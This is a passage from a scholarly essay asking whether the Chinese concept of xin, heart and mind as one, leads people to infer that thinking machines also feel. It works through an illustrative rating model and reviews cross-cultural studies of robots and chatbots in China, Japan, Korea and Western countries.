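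| Baby | 2 | 7 |
| Adult | 7 | 7 |

The correlation between Mei's ratings is only 0.64, because she rates the beetle and the baby much higher for feeling than for thinking. If she answered several questions of each kind, a factor analysis would probably put thinking and feeling into separate groups. Yet she rates no being in the table lower for feeling than for thinking. If she kept to this pattern and rated a machine 6 for thinking, she would have to rate it at least 6 for feeling, as the argument predicts.

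This reply is correct about the method, so the result from China does not refute the inference premise. It also saves a version of the transmission premise, in which people inherited a belief that thought requires feeling rather than a single category containing both. But the reply applies equally to the Americans, who produced the same three groups as the Chinese adults and so might also believe that thought requires feeling. The reply therefore provides no evidence that the two countries differ, although it removes evidence that they don't.

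The reply is also weaker for pain and hunger than for emotions. Weisman, speaking about the participants in general, told Sloat that people sometimes attribute bodily abilities to a being without cognitive ones, and sometimes do the reverse. If Chinese participants also credited some beings with memory but no pain, they do not believe that every kind of thinking requires every kind of feeling, and the defender would have to limit the argument to emotions such as joy and pride.

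The individual answers would tell us more than the factor analysis does. For example, a researcher could compare how many Chinese and American adults said that a cell phone can remember things but cannot feel happy. A person who believes that remembering requires feeling should not give that pair of answers, though she might if by "remember" she meant only that the phone stores numbers.

Rudnev and colleagues provide some better evidence for the defender. They asked people in 12 countries to compare ten individuals, including a scientist, a politician, a twelve-year-old and themselves, on how each would approach a difficult choice with no clear right answer. The characteristics compared included thinking logically, controlling emotions and caring about others' feelings. The Chinese sample was 225 Mandarin speakers with an average age of about 23.

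The same two dimensions appeared in every region. Reflective orientation included logical thinking, and socio-emotional awareness included attention to feelings. The two correlated at 0.84 in China, compared with 0.58 in Canada and the United States. So Chinese participants distinguished the two dimensions, but when they judged one person more reflective than another, they usually judged that person more emotionally aware too.

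The defender needs this pattern because it shows that capacities can form separate groups in both countries and still be more closely related in one of them. But the concept of xin probably did not produce it. The correlation was 0.88 in India, 0.83 in South Africa, 0.77 in Slovakia, and 0.75 in Japan and Korea, which the researchers combined. Japan and Korea share the traditional view of the heart as the seat of the mind, so if that tradition strengthened the correlation, theirs should have been higher than the others.

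The detailed results from China do not point to a unified ideal of heart and mind either. When Chinese participants considered two people equally reflective, they tended to rate the more emotionally aware one as less wise. North American participants did not show this effect. The Chinese result may not be reliable, because the two qualities correlate at 0.84 and are hard to separate statistically. In China, taking other people's perspectives also counted as emotional awareness and loaded negatively on reflective orientation. People who thought understanding others involved heart and mind as one would presumably have connected it with both.

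Rudnev and colleagues suggest that the correlations may reflect a halo effect, in which a good overall impression of a person raises every rating. They say this would fit earlier research in which East Asians perceived things more holistically than North Americans. All ten individuals were also people, who both think and feel, so participants never had to decide whether one could exist without the other. A halo effect could extend to machines, though. Someone who admires an AI's reasoning might rate it higher on every good quality, including warmth, without believing that reasoning requires feeling.

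## Whether a unified view raises ratings of feeling or lowers ratings of thought

A viewer who believes that nothing can think without feeling cannot consistently say that the geometry machine thinks but does not feel. She can infer that it feels because it thinks (an upward inference), or that it doesn't really think because it doesn't feel (a downward inference). Both inferences are valid, but the inference premise depends on people making the upward one.

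Someone with a unified view of heart and mind might infer that a machine feels because it seems to think, or that it doesn't think because it seems not to feel, depending on which judgment she was surer of beforehand. Americans who read about the fictional assistant Corion inferred feeling from autonomy and, somewhat more strongly, autonomy from feeling. If the unified concept of xin strengthened both inferences equally, it might lower ratings of machines' thought more than it raised ratings of their feeling.

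### An illustration with numbers

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. An observer rates a machine from 1 to 7. Taken separately, the evidence suggests a thinking rating of a = 6 and a feeling rating of e = 2. She then chooses final ratings, A for thinking and E for feeling, that make this sum as small as possible:

w(A − a)² + v(E − e)² + k(A − E)²

The first two terms grow as her ratings move away from the evidence. The weight w represents how sure she is about the machine's thinking, and v how sure she is about its lack of feeling. The last term grows with the difference between her two ratings, and k is the strength of her coupling. The sum is smallest when the remaining gap is

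A − E = (a − e) / (1 + k/w + k/v).

Her thinking rating is then k/w times this gap below the evidence, and her feeling rating is k/v times this gap above it.

| Observer | w | v | k | Thinking | Feeling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coupling | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Coupling, equally sure of both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.67 | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| Coupling, surer that machines do not feel | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4.29 | 2.57 | 1.71 |
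| Coupling, surer that the machine thinks | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5.43 | 3.71 | 1.71 |

Coupling always narrows the gap, but thinking falls v/w times as far as feeling rises, whatever the value of k. For the observer who is surer that machines do not feel, thinking falls by 1.71 points and feeling rises by only 0.57. Her concept of mind helps determine how much of the gap closes, but which rating moves further depends only on her confidence about machines. The argument about xin concerns the concept of mind and does not include this confidence.

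The rise in feeling could be very hard to detect, because Westerners seem to have some coupling too. Suppose a Western respondent has a coupling of 0.5, a Chinese respondent has a coupling of 1, and both are three times as sure that the machine lacks feeling as they are that it thinks. The Western respondent would rate the machine 4.80 for thinking and 2.40 for feeling, and the Chinese respondent would rate it 4.29 and 2.57. The Chinese respondent's rating for feeling is higher, as the argument predicts, but only by 0.17 points, while their rating for thinking is lower by 0.51 points.

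The model penalises any difference between the two ratings, while the belief it represents is only that thinking requires feeling. The model would therefore change a baby's ratings from 2 for thinking and 7 for feeling to 3.67 and 5.33, although someone with that belief has no reason to rate babies differently. This simplification doesn't matter for machines, because their thinking rating is higher than their feeling rating.

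In the model, coupling raises the rating of feeling a little unless the observer is completely certain that the machine has no feeling. Several Chinese writers give reasons for being certain of this, or nearly so.

### A heart of flesh and blood

One reason is that xin is part of a living body. Shen (2026), in *心脏与心灵* ("the heart and the mind"), argues that the classical word means the physical heart, which keeps a person alive and also does the knowing. Shen considers it a mistake to read the thinking heart of the Confucians, as many do, as a mind in the modern Western sense, a spirit separate from the body.

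If Shen is right, anyone who uses the classical concept has a simple reason to deny that a computer has xin. An English speaker can say that a machine has no heart without implying anything about its intelligence, because she assigns intelligence to the mind. But for someone who assigns both thinking and feeling to xin, a machine without xin neither thinks nor feels. A unified concept can therefore make it easier to infer that a machine without a heart doesn't think.

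But writers in the tradition disagree about what xin consists of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classical writers held that thoughts, emotions and intentions are all forms of *qi*, which they first identified with the blood and breath of living animals. This early view would exclude machines. Later it became common in China to think that everything consists of *qi*, which would include machines. According to the encyclopedia, this later view can be read as a form of panpsychism, the theory that mind is present throughout nature, but need not be.

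Consisting of *qi* would not be enough to give a machine a heart-mind (*xin*), since a stone also consists of *qi* and few people think that stones deliberate. In Mengzi, the heart-mind is the part of a person's *qi* that guides the rest. Someone who wanted to credit a machine with a heart-mind would have to argue that some part of it plays that role. A sceptic could reply that playing a guiding role is not enough, since a thermostat guides a boiler.

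The Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) said that xin is not a lump of flesh and that it is present wherever there is awareness. *The Contemporary Cognitive Value of Differentiating Between "Heart" and "Brain"* (Wang Qian, 2023) quotes this passage, along with a saying that Mengzi attributes to Confucius, that the heart stays if one holds on to it and disappears if one lets go, which can hardly describe the organ in the chest. On this view, the machine's materials don't matter, but it would have to be aware of something, and the sceptic doubts that it is.

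Other philosophers who write in Chinese reach similar conclusions about the body without relying on xin. Xu (2023), in *人工智能可能具有想象力吗?* ("Can AI have imagination?"), starts from the Japanese philosopher Miki Kiyoshi's view that the body is central to imagination. Xu argues that ChatGPT cannot grasp the real meaning of expressions that depend on bodily feeling because it has no body. He expects robots with bodies to keep part of this defect because they are made of different material from living things.

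This is a clear case of the downward inference. Xu starts from the machine's lack of bodily feeling and therefore credits it with less understanding and imagination. His reasoning also shows that a person can make this inference without the concept of xin, so lower ratings of AI's thinking from Chinese respondents would not be enough to show that they were using the concept.

Buddhist ideas can lead to the same conclusion. Han (2020), in *機器之心* ("the heart of the machine"), asks whether AI meets the definition of a sentient being in Theravada Buddhism, the tradition based on the early Pali scriptures. That tradition describes a human being as a combination of five "aggregates": bodily form, feeling, perception, mental formations and consciousness. In Han's account, pleasure and pain arise during cognition. This view is closer than most Confucian texts to the claim that all thinking involves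 feeling, so it might seem to favour the upward inference.

Han, by contrast, has a concept of mind that ties feeling closely to thought, and uses it to separate machines from minds. Han argues that AI has no pleasure or pain in its cognition and that its cognitive process is entirely different from a human being's. In Han's view, AI cannot form a continuous consciousness, produce karma or be reborn, and for now it counts only as a mechanical simulation of intelligence.

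### A heart that grows among people

Besides the body, another obstacle is that Confucians describe xin as something a person develops by living with others. *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI* (Seok, 2024) reports that many Confucian scholars regard "Confucian AI" as a contradiction in terms. They cite a line from the *Analects* that the exemplary person is not a vessel. Seok takes "vessel" to mean a limited tool that delivers only the appearance of virtue. Virtues such as human-heartedness grow when someone acts as a daughter, friend or official, and a program has no such relationships.

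The *Analects* gives examples of rituals that train a person to have the right feelings toward others. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how Confucius took on a solemn expression when he saw someone in mourning dress, even a close associate, and bowed from his carriage to mourners he passed. An engineer could easily build a robot that bows to mourners, but a Confucian would object that the bowing trains no sympathy in the robot, because it had none to begin with.

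*Too Perfect to Be Like a Human* applies a similar objection to robots that care for elderly and chronically ill people. It argues that emotional AI can at best simulate emotional interaction, that it lacks real emotions and a virtuous character, and that it cannot create what Confucians would recognise as emotional resonance with the patient. The paper also draws on the philosopher John Searle's example of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Searle's example was originally about understanding, not emotion, so it also supports doubts about the machine's thinking.

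The argument from relationships is less final than the argument from flesh, because machines can acquire relationships. An AI companion that has talked with a widower every evening for five years has some kind of history with him. Chan (2025), in *Enactive Moral Agency in Wang Yangming*, argues that any moral mind must be expressed through embodied interaction. A program that sorts invoices cannot easily meet that requirement, but a nursing robot at least interacts with patients through a body.

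Seok thinks engineers could train AI to recognise the duties of particular roles and to develop dispositions suited to particular relationships. He does not claim that such a machine would feel anything, and he leaves open whether the Confucian heart-mind is computational and whether a machine could learn its emotional dispositions and inner dedication. Someone could therefore accept his whole proposal and still give the machine a low rating for feeling.

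### Thinking with the heart and thinking with the brain

A person can also avoid both inferences by deciding that machines do a kind of thinking that does not require feeling. Wang Qian does this by distinguishing two everyday Chinese expressions. *Yongxin* ("using the heart") means grasping a situation as a whole through intuition and experience, with knowledge, emotion and will working together, while *dongnao* ("moving the brain") means reasoning by rules. He holds that AI mainly does *dongnao* and cannot replace *yongxin*.

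Wang Qian supports the distinction with brain science, assigning *dongnao* mainly to the left half of the brain and *yongxin* to the right half and the limbic system, which is involved in emotion. Dividing the brain into a logical left and an intuitive right is an oversimplification, but his distinction does not depend on it. His examples from speech are more convincing. Chinese speakers call a close and caring person *tiexin*, roughly "close to the heart", and would never substitute "brain" for "heart" in that word. They talk about moving the brain when someone studies a technical subject, and about a sincere heart when someone deals with other people.

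Wang Qian's article complicates the argument about xin because he defends traditional heart-thinking yet readily describes thinking without feeling. He complains that most people in China today confuse the two kinds of thinking and can hardly say what using the heart means. He blames translators who used xin for Western ideas, as in the Chinese words for psychology and idealism. If he is right about ordinary speakers, few of them have a clear traditional concept to apply to a machine.

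Yang (2023), in *人工智慧是否「具有思想」？* ("Does AI 'have thought'?"), uses the work of the philosopher Edmund Husserl to make a similar distinction. According to Yang, AI "can think" and has systematic knowledge, but it does not yet "have thought", which requires a living body and perceptions that are open to the world and other people. As with *xiang* and *sikao*, answers to a survey question would depend on which Chinese phrase it used.

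Zhang makes a similar concession. She writes that AI has no xin but is fit for use, and that whether its use does good or harm depends on the human heart. She also recommends more research on machine-style "thinking", putting the word in quotation marks.

### Writers who leave room for a machine heart

The AI scientist Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, says the future of AI depends on building a "heart" for the machine, according to CGTN's *Chinese philosophy aligns well with development of AI* (2023). He uses "heart" to mean a system of values, an idea he takes from Wang Yangming, and a process of learning, for which he cites the earlier Confucian Zhu Xi. He argues that a machine without needs does not know what to do.

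This is one of the most direct ways of allowing a machine to have xin. Needs are close to desires, and someone who thought a machine had desires might well credit it with disappointment when it failed. But this offers limited support for the inference premise, because Zhu treats the heart as something engineers still have to build and does not infer it from the thinking machines already do.

The word "heart" can also mean something unrelated to feeling. Zhang and Yu defend their view that machines have no xin with arguments from the American philosophers Thomas Nagel and Donald Davidson. For example, a full moon may make a Chinese viewer think of family reunion and a European think of madness, and they argue that no physical description can capture such culturally shaped states. Yet they end by urging China to give its AI a "Chinese heart", by which they mean better Chinese training data,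 ethical rules in algorithms and products suited to Chinese needs. If a survey asked whether an AI has a heart, people could answer yes and mean only that it has the right values.

Wei (2025), in *人工智能发展如何抉择* ("How should AI develop?"), distinguishes AI without xin, AI with xin, and, between them, AI with "as-if xin", which behaves as if it had a mind. Wei places present AI in the first group and says nobody knows whether engineers could ever build the second. Wei would rather they aim for as-if xin, because a conscious machine could cause much more trouble. Chatbots with "as-if emotions", for example, may help people with their mental health. The middle category lets a respondent say that a machine responds warmly without crediting it with warmth.

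Others would include AI in the moral community without settling what it feels. Big Think (2025), in an excerpt from a book on AI in China, reports that the philosophers Li Chenyang and Yao Zhongqiu would extend the Confucian ethic of "graded love" to AI. In this ethic, people owe the most to their families and progressively less to others. Li and Yao would count AI among the *wu*, creatures or things with which people can have friendly and mutually beneficial relationships. Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* also reports that some Confucian and Daoist scholars are considering AI as a companion or friend. It adds that many Chinese philosophers are not convinced that machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence.

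Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person Is Not a Tool*, quotes the scholar Song Bing, who wants the values that guide technology to cover "conscious" machines if any exist in the future. The quotation marks are Song's, and her proposal doesn't commit her to any view about present machines. Nishigaki, in *The Future of Kokoro in the AI Era*, is similarly open about the Japanese *kokoro*, saying that whether a machine can have one depends on which of *kokoro*'s many aspects one means.

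None of these proposals depends on the inference that AI must feel because it thinks. The writers who allow that a machine could have a heart appeal to values, learning, relationships or future possibilities. Xu and Han come closest to reasoning from one half of the mind to the other, but they argue from AI's lack of feeling to a lower estimate of its thought.

### The price of denying thought

A defender of the inference premise can reply that the downward inference becomes harder to maintain as machines improve. It is harder to deny that a system thinks if it proves theorems, writes software and explains its steps than if it is a robot that only babbles and moves its eyebrows. Someone who holds that thinking requires feeling may therefore have to accept that the more capable system also feels.

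Wei provides a small piece of evidence for this. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and Wei says the release intensified the debate about whether AI is conscious. R1 reasoned better than earlier models, but there was no new reason to think it had emotions. If Wei is right, an advance in thinking prompted people to ask about experience. But they may have asked without concluding that AI is conscious, and Wei also describes a common view that an AI without consciousness has only the functions of intelligence and not intelligence itself.

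Some philosophers are also changing their approach to AI. Sun, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *哲学 AI* ("philosophical AI"), criticise philosophy that merely tries to establish an "ontological isolation" between humans and AI, that is, to treat them as fundamentally different kinds of being. They want philosophers to help shape AI and to let it change their own work. This position goes against the habit of finding a new reason for denial after each advance, but it does not commit them to the view that AI feels.

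The model suggests limits to the defender's reply. For the observer who is surer that machines do not feel (v = 3, k = 1), increasing her confidence in the machine's thinking from w = 1 to w = 3 raises her thinking rating from 4.29 to 5.20, but her feeling rating only from 2.57 to 2.80. Even complete certainty about the thinking would raise her feeling rating only to 3. Better machines would mostly restore the thinking rating that the downward inference had lowered. Her feeling rating would rise much further only with a stronger coupling or more doubt about whether machines lack feeling.

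That doubt may grow or shrink. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, reports that the public is increasingly ready to attribute consciousness to AI. Yet Comșa also quotes a March 2026 answer from Google's Gemini 3 Flash denying that it had feelings or an inner life. Comșa attributes such answers mainly to how companies train their models, and regards them as poor evidence either way. Still, a user who takes them at face value will become surer that the machine feels nothing, even as its reasoning impresses her more.

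People don't always need to see impressive thinking to attribute consciousness to a machine. In an earlier study that Comșa describes, most participants were willing to attribute at least some consciousness to the language model GPT-3, a voice chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner, which few people would consider capable of sophisticated thought.

The distinction between heart-thinking and brain-thinking is a more serious problem for the defender, because it makes it easy again to deny that machines feel. A respondent can rate the machine 6 for planning and memory and 2 for feeling, and still reserve "real" thinking for beings with hearts. Her survey answers would not show that she has a unified concept of heart and mind.

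How long she can maintain this position depends on how she defines heart-thinking. Wang Qian defines it partly by tasks, and says that AI will not imagine or create on its own or have intuitions. He submitted his article in January 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and such claims become harder to defend as machines improve. He also says that AI cannot draw on the experience of a whole body or produce a conscience of its own. Someone who requires bodily experience could keep that requirement however well machines performed on tests. The defender's reply therefore works against people who deny that machines think because of tasks machines cannot do, but it has little force against people who base their denial on the nature of machines, such as their lack of a body.

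### Korean readers and AI text

One experiment in East Asia gives some idea of which signs of thinking or feeling make a machine seem conscious. In *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) took 99 passages from 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic. Three of the researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features, including logical reasoning, knowledge, empathy, the expression of the AI's own emotions, and "metacognitive self-reflection" (the AI reflecting on itself and its inner states). The team then recruited 123 South Korean adults from the general public. The participants knew that an AI had written the text, read a short explanation of subjective consciousness, and rated how conscious each passage made the AI seem.

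Kang and colleagues analysed each participant separately, using the eight features to predict that person's 99 ratings. The predictions were statistically significant for 82 of the 123 people. Among these, self-reflection significantly raised perceived consciousness for 39 people, and emotional expression did so for 35. Knowledge was the main feature that lowered it, significantly so for 39. Empathy made little difference, so participants seem to have responded more to an AI that talked about its own emotions than to one that understood theirs.

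Answers that showed knowledge made the AI seem less conscious, which seems to count against the inference premise. If Koreans readily inferred feeling from thought, one might expect such answers to make the AI seem more conscious. Logical reasoning was also not among the main influences that made the AI seem more conscious. Kang and colleagues conclude that people treat intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions when they judge AI.

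But all the passages came from the same model. A participant who read a moving passage and then a dry list of facts may have thought Claude was highly intelligent throughout, and simply seen no sign of an inner life in the list. The experiment shows which passages make a model seem conscious, whereas the premise is about what people infer once they accept that a machine thinks.

The result for self-reflection fits the premise slightly better, since reflecting on oneself is a kind of thinking. But a passage in which an AI examines its inner states comes close to claiming that it has some, so participants may have responded to that claim rather than to the quality of the thought. The features also overlapped. Kang and colleagues allowed the other seven to predict up to about 90 percent of the variation in any one feature, so the separate effects of emotion and self-reflection are uncertain.

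The researchers also sorted participants into seven groups according to what influenced them, and fluent language raised perceived consciousness in one group and lowered it in another. Even if all the participants had inherited one concept of mind, they did not look for the same signs. Those who knew more about language models or used them more often rated the AI as more likely to be conscious, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.31, respectively. Familiarity may have raised the estimates, or people who already found chatbots lifelike may have used them more.

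Kang and colleagues asked about consciousness, which includes more than emotion, and did not ask participants how well the AI could think, so their data cannot be used to measure how closely ratings of feeling and thought are linked. They also studied only Koreans and did not measure whether anyone thought of heart and mind as one. American readers might respond to those 99 passages in the same way.

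## What comparisons between countries show about machines

If the argument about xin is right, Chinese respondents should credit a capable machine with more feeling than Western respondents do, so ratings from Korea or the United States alone cannot confirm it. To test this, researchers would have to ask Chinese and Western respondents the same questions about the same machine, with separate questions for thinking and feeling. Most have instead measured related things, such as whether a machine seems warm or humanlike, or whether people would enjoy talking to it.

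Answers to these questions can differ from judgments about whether something has feelings. A recorded voice that wishes passengers a pleasant journey sounds friendly, but nobody thinks it feels anything. A man shaking with rage feels a great deal without seeming warm. Some people may be comfortable with a robot because they believe it has no feelings and cannot resent them.

### Robots in Australia, China and Italy

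*Subhuman, inhuman, and superhuman* (Haslam, Kashima and colleagues, 2008) is one of the oldest of the few studies in which researchers asked people in China and the West about specific mental capacities. The researchers wanted to understand dehumanization, the denial of humanness to other people, which often involves likening them to animals or machines. They therefore examined which mental capacities respondents in Australia, China and Italy thought separated humans from animals, robots and supernatural beings.

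People in all three countries saw similar differences between humans and other beings. They saw robots as lacking mainly capacities related to emotion and desire. They saw animals as lacking higher cognition and refined emotion but having better perception than humans, and supernatural beings as surpassing humans in both cognition and perception. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* notes that the human-animal and human-robot contrasts closely resemble the two dimensions in the 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues.

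Chinese respondents, like the Australians and Italians, denied robots emotion and desire more firmly than thought. If their concept of mind had made thinking without feeling hard to conceive, they should have credited robots with some emotion or denied them thought just as firmly. This counts against a strong version of the argument, on which people who use the concept of xin see no gap between thought and feeling in machines. The gap could still be smaller in China than in the other countries.

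The study also predates today's AI. In 2008 respondents probably pictured robotic factory arms, toys and film characters, and many may have doubted that robots think in any serious sense. They might have judged a modern chatbot differently.

### A service robot on video

A later comparison of China and the United States fits the prediction better. In *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) showed each of 219 Chinese and 180 American participants one of two videos of a person talking to a robot, each just over half a minute long. In one, the robot stood still and spoke without emotion. In the other, the same robot moved its hands, nodded and expressed strong emotions in its answers. The conversation was in English, with Chinese subtitles for the Chinese participants.

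Participants then rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7. For anthropomorphism, they rated whether it seemed machine-like or human-like, fake or natural, and unconscious or conscious. Warmth meant being friendly, well-intentioned, warm and sincere, and competence meant being capable, efficient, intelligent and skillful. The researchers also measured social distance by asking whether participants could imagine the robot as a friend.

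| Average rating | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 4.80 | 4.34 |
| Warmth | 5.61 | 4.77 |
| Competence | 5.09 | 5.02 |
| Social distance | 3.28 | 4.19 |

The two groups rated the robot about equally competent, but Chinese participants found it much warmer. They rated its warmth half a point above its competence, whereas Americans rated its warmth a quarter of a point below its competence. If warmth stood for feeling and competence for thinking, these results would match the argument's prediction of similar ratings for thought in both countries and higher ratings for feeling in China. The similar competence ratings also make it unlikely that Chinese participants simply tended to give higher ratings.

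But warmth ratings are a poor measure of whether people credit a robot with feeling, since people can find a robot friendly without thinking it feels anything. The question about consciousness is a better measure, and so is the rating for "sincere", because a sincere speaker means what she says. Li and colleagues averaged these with other questions, so their results do not show whether Chinese participants gave higher ratings on those two.

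The two samples also came from different online panels, and about 46 percent of the Chinese participants were 25 or younger, compared with 12 percent of the Americans. Age probably does not explain the difference in warmth ratings. Older Chinese participants found the robot warmer than younger ones did, so an older Chinese sample might have rated it even higher.

The two videos also allow a rough comparison of how closely judgments of warmth and competence go together in each country. The expressive robot seemed warmer in both countries, by 0.75 points in China and 0.61 in the United States. It also seemed more competent, by 0.82 points in China but only 0.31 in the United States. Judging by the standard errors, a difference in competence that large between the countries would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

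This could mean that Chinese participants connect emotion with ability more closely than Americans do. But they would then be inferring ability from apparent emotion, whereas the argument about xin depends on people inferring feeling from thinking. A simpler possibility is that Chinese participants gave more credit to a robot that gestured while it talked because it was visibly doing more than one that stood still.

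### Bonding with a chatbot

Folk, Wu and Heine (2025) provide the largest body of favorable evidence in *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (*Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology*). They ran two studies with 1,659 participants in total and mainly asked how people felt about forming a social bond with a chatbot.

The first study involved 675 students at a Canadian university, 419 of East Asian descent and 256 of European descent. The students first rated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot, a friend or a stranger. Both groups preferred a friend to a chatbot, but the preference was smaller among the East Asian students, at 1.60 standard deviations compared with 2.85 among the European students. The preference for a stranger over a chatbot was also smaller among the East Asian students, at 0.23 standard deviations compared with 0.99.

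The students then read a text conversation. The researchers told a random selection of them that both speakers were human, and told the rest that one was a chatbot. Everyone learned that one human speaker had felt emotionally connected to the other speaker afterwards and could imagine a lasting friendship. Students in both cultural groups approved less and felt more unnerved when the partner was a chatbot, but these differences were smaller among East Asian students.

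East Asian students born outside Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than those born in Canada did (averages of 2.83 and 2.56). This suggests that growing up in Canada makes a difference, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. The difference fits the idea that people absorb attitudes to machines from the culture around them, but it does not show that they absorb a concept of mind.

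Folk, Wu and Heine used a mediation analysis to test whether anthropomorphism, attributing human characteristics to something that is not human, could explain the cultural difference. The analysis estimates how much more the East Asian students anthropomorphized than the European students, and how much more people who anthropomorphized expected to enjoy a chatbot than others of the same background. Multiplying the two gives the part of the cultural difference that anthropomorphism might account for. For example, if East Asian students rated robots 0.3 points higher on consciousness, and each extra point went with 0.2 points more expected enjoyment, this part would be 0.06 points.

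The overall measure of anthropomorphism did not significantly account for any of the difference in the first study. The researchers then tested one of its questions alone, which asked to what extent the average robot has consciousness. Answers to that question accounted for 0.06 points of the difference, only about a tenth, and left 0.49 unexplained. The researchers chose the question after seeing the first result, which makes a chance finding more likely.

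The second study was preregistered and used a new eight-question scale to measure how much people anthropomorphize technology. In it, 314 adults in China, 310 in Japan and 360 in the United States answered in their own languages. Chinese participants anthropomorphized technology most and Americans least. Chinese participants also expected to enjoy a chatbot more than a stranger, while Americans expected the reverse. Chinese participants approved of the bond about equally with a chatbot or a human, but Americans approved significantly less of the bond with a chatbot.

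The results for Japan were more mixed. Japanese participants were more positive than Americans about talking to a chatbot themselves. But when they judged somebody else's bond, a chatbot partner lowered their approval about as much as it lowered the Americans'. Participants in the three countries also did not differ clearly in how much more unnerving they found a chatbot than a human partner.

This time, anthropomorphism accounted for a significant part of the difference in expected enjoyment between China and the United States and between Japan and the United States. It still did when the researchers took account of animism and exposure to technology. The East Asian participants generally expected to enjoy talking to friends and strangers less than the Western participants did, so they weren't simply more enthusiastic about conversation.

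The second study therefore gives good evidence that Chinese adults anthropomorphize technology more than American adults. One reason for caution is that about a third of the Chinese participants, compared with a tenth of the Americans, failed a question about whether their conversation partner was a chatbot or a human. The researchers excluded everyone who failed from the main analysis, but the countries still differed significantly in enjoyment and approval when these participants were included.

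These results are harder to connect to xin. Folk, Wu and Heine compared overall anthropomorphism scores and did not ask separately how well a chatbot thinks and how much it feels. Chinese participants may have credited technology with more of both, in which case the gap between the two could be as wide as in the United States. Mediation also does not establish whether anthropomorphism came first. People who look forward to talking to chatbots may come to see them as more human, and the researchers suggest that use and anthropomorphism could reinforce each other.

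### What people write about chatbots

Results from social media differ. In *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) analyzed about a million posts about chatbots and voice assistants such as Siri on Twitter and its Chinese counterpart, Weibo. They used word embeddings, which place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, to estimate whether people described the agents in terms associated with warmth or coldness, and with competence or incompetence. A positive score means warm or competent.

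Warmth scores were 0.90 in the United States and 0.22 in China, and competence scores were 1.23 and −0.07. American posts therefore linked these agents more strongly with both qualities, contrary to what the service-robot experiment would suggest. Warmth scored higher than competence in China and lower in the United States, but this only weakly supports the argument, which predicts more feeling in China, not just more warmth relative to competence.

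The scores for particular kinds of agents also make the overall scores hard to interpret. Voice assistants scored 0.42 for warmth in China and −0.16 in the United States, and agents with a physical body, such as robots, scored 0.64 and −0.48. These differences favor the prediction. But the American scores for competence were −0.82 for text-based agents and −1.09 for agents with a body, which do not obviously fit with a score of 1.23 for agents in general. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither set of scores should count for much.

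People also post about chatbots for different reasons in the two countries. Tasks such as setting alarms and playing songs made up 44 percent of the tweets but 11 percent of the Weibo posts. Chatting, joking and flirting with the agent made up 17 percent of the Weibo posts and 4 percent of the tweets. A request for Siri to set an alarm doesn't describe Siri's mind, but it still affects which words appear near its name. People who joke and flirt with a machine may be more inclined to credit it with feeling, or they may enjoy doing so because they know nobody's feelings are at stake.

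### Live conversations in ten countries

In most of these studies, participants read about a machine or watched one. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) instead had 1,100 people in ten countries (200 in the United States and 100 in each of the others) talk to a chatbot in their own language for about four minutes. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and kept to everyday topics such as food. The researchers told participants they were talking to a chatbot, and instructed the chatbot not to claim to be human or to have emotions.

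Participants then rated it from 1, completely machine-like, to 5, completely humanlike. The countries fell into two clusters. Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil averaged 3.98, while the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea averaged 3.29, a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. The researchers planned to include China but could not because the model was inaccessible there at the time.

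Japan and South Korea were in the same cluster as the United States and Germany, and the higher ratings came from countries outside the tradition of xin. This is not what one would expect if East Asian concepts of mind made people more willing to humanize machines. The Japanese result is also surprising because Japanese adults anthropomorphized technology more than Americans did in the study by Folk, Wu and Heine. The two findings can both be true, since a person may believe that technology in general has something like a mind and still find a particular chatbot stilted, especially if it writes their language less naturally than English.

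The clusters are weaker evidence than they look, though, because the researchers noticed them in the data without having predicted them, and a cluster average can hide differences between countries. The question about human-likeness also seems to have measured the chatbot's conversational style more than whether participants thought it had a mind. When participants explained what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32 percent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 percent its understanding of the user's perspective and 23 percent its response speed. Fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. Someone could find the chatbot humanlike because it replied at a natural pace, without considering whether it felt anything.

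Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked about the chatbot's mind, and across the ten countries 90 percent of participants rated it as intelligent, 78 percent as empathetic and 75 percent as conscious. These figures are much closer together than the American ratings of ChatGPT collected by Colombatto and colleagues, who asked about emotions such as guilt and hope. Participants who called the chatbot empathetic may have meant only that it responds considerately. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked about feelings too, but the country comparison they emphasize covers only human-likeness, so it does not show whether Japanese or Korean participants credited the chatbot with more feeling.

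In a second experiment, the researchers varied how the chatbot behaved with 2,400 people in six countries. The most humanlike version had a name, an informal style, varied response times and a warm, empathetic manner. Participants rated it as more humanlike than the most machine-like version, but not as significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

Japan was the only East Asian country in this experiment. Humanlike design did not significantly increase Japanese ratings of human-likeness. The version with the name and the informal style but without the empathetic manner made Japanese participants less willing to use the AI again, see it as a friend or trust it. These results are only suggestive, because about 100 people in each country saw each version, but they do not fit the idea that Japanese culture readily welcomes machines as fellow minds.

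### Are Japan and Korea fair tests?

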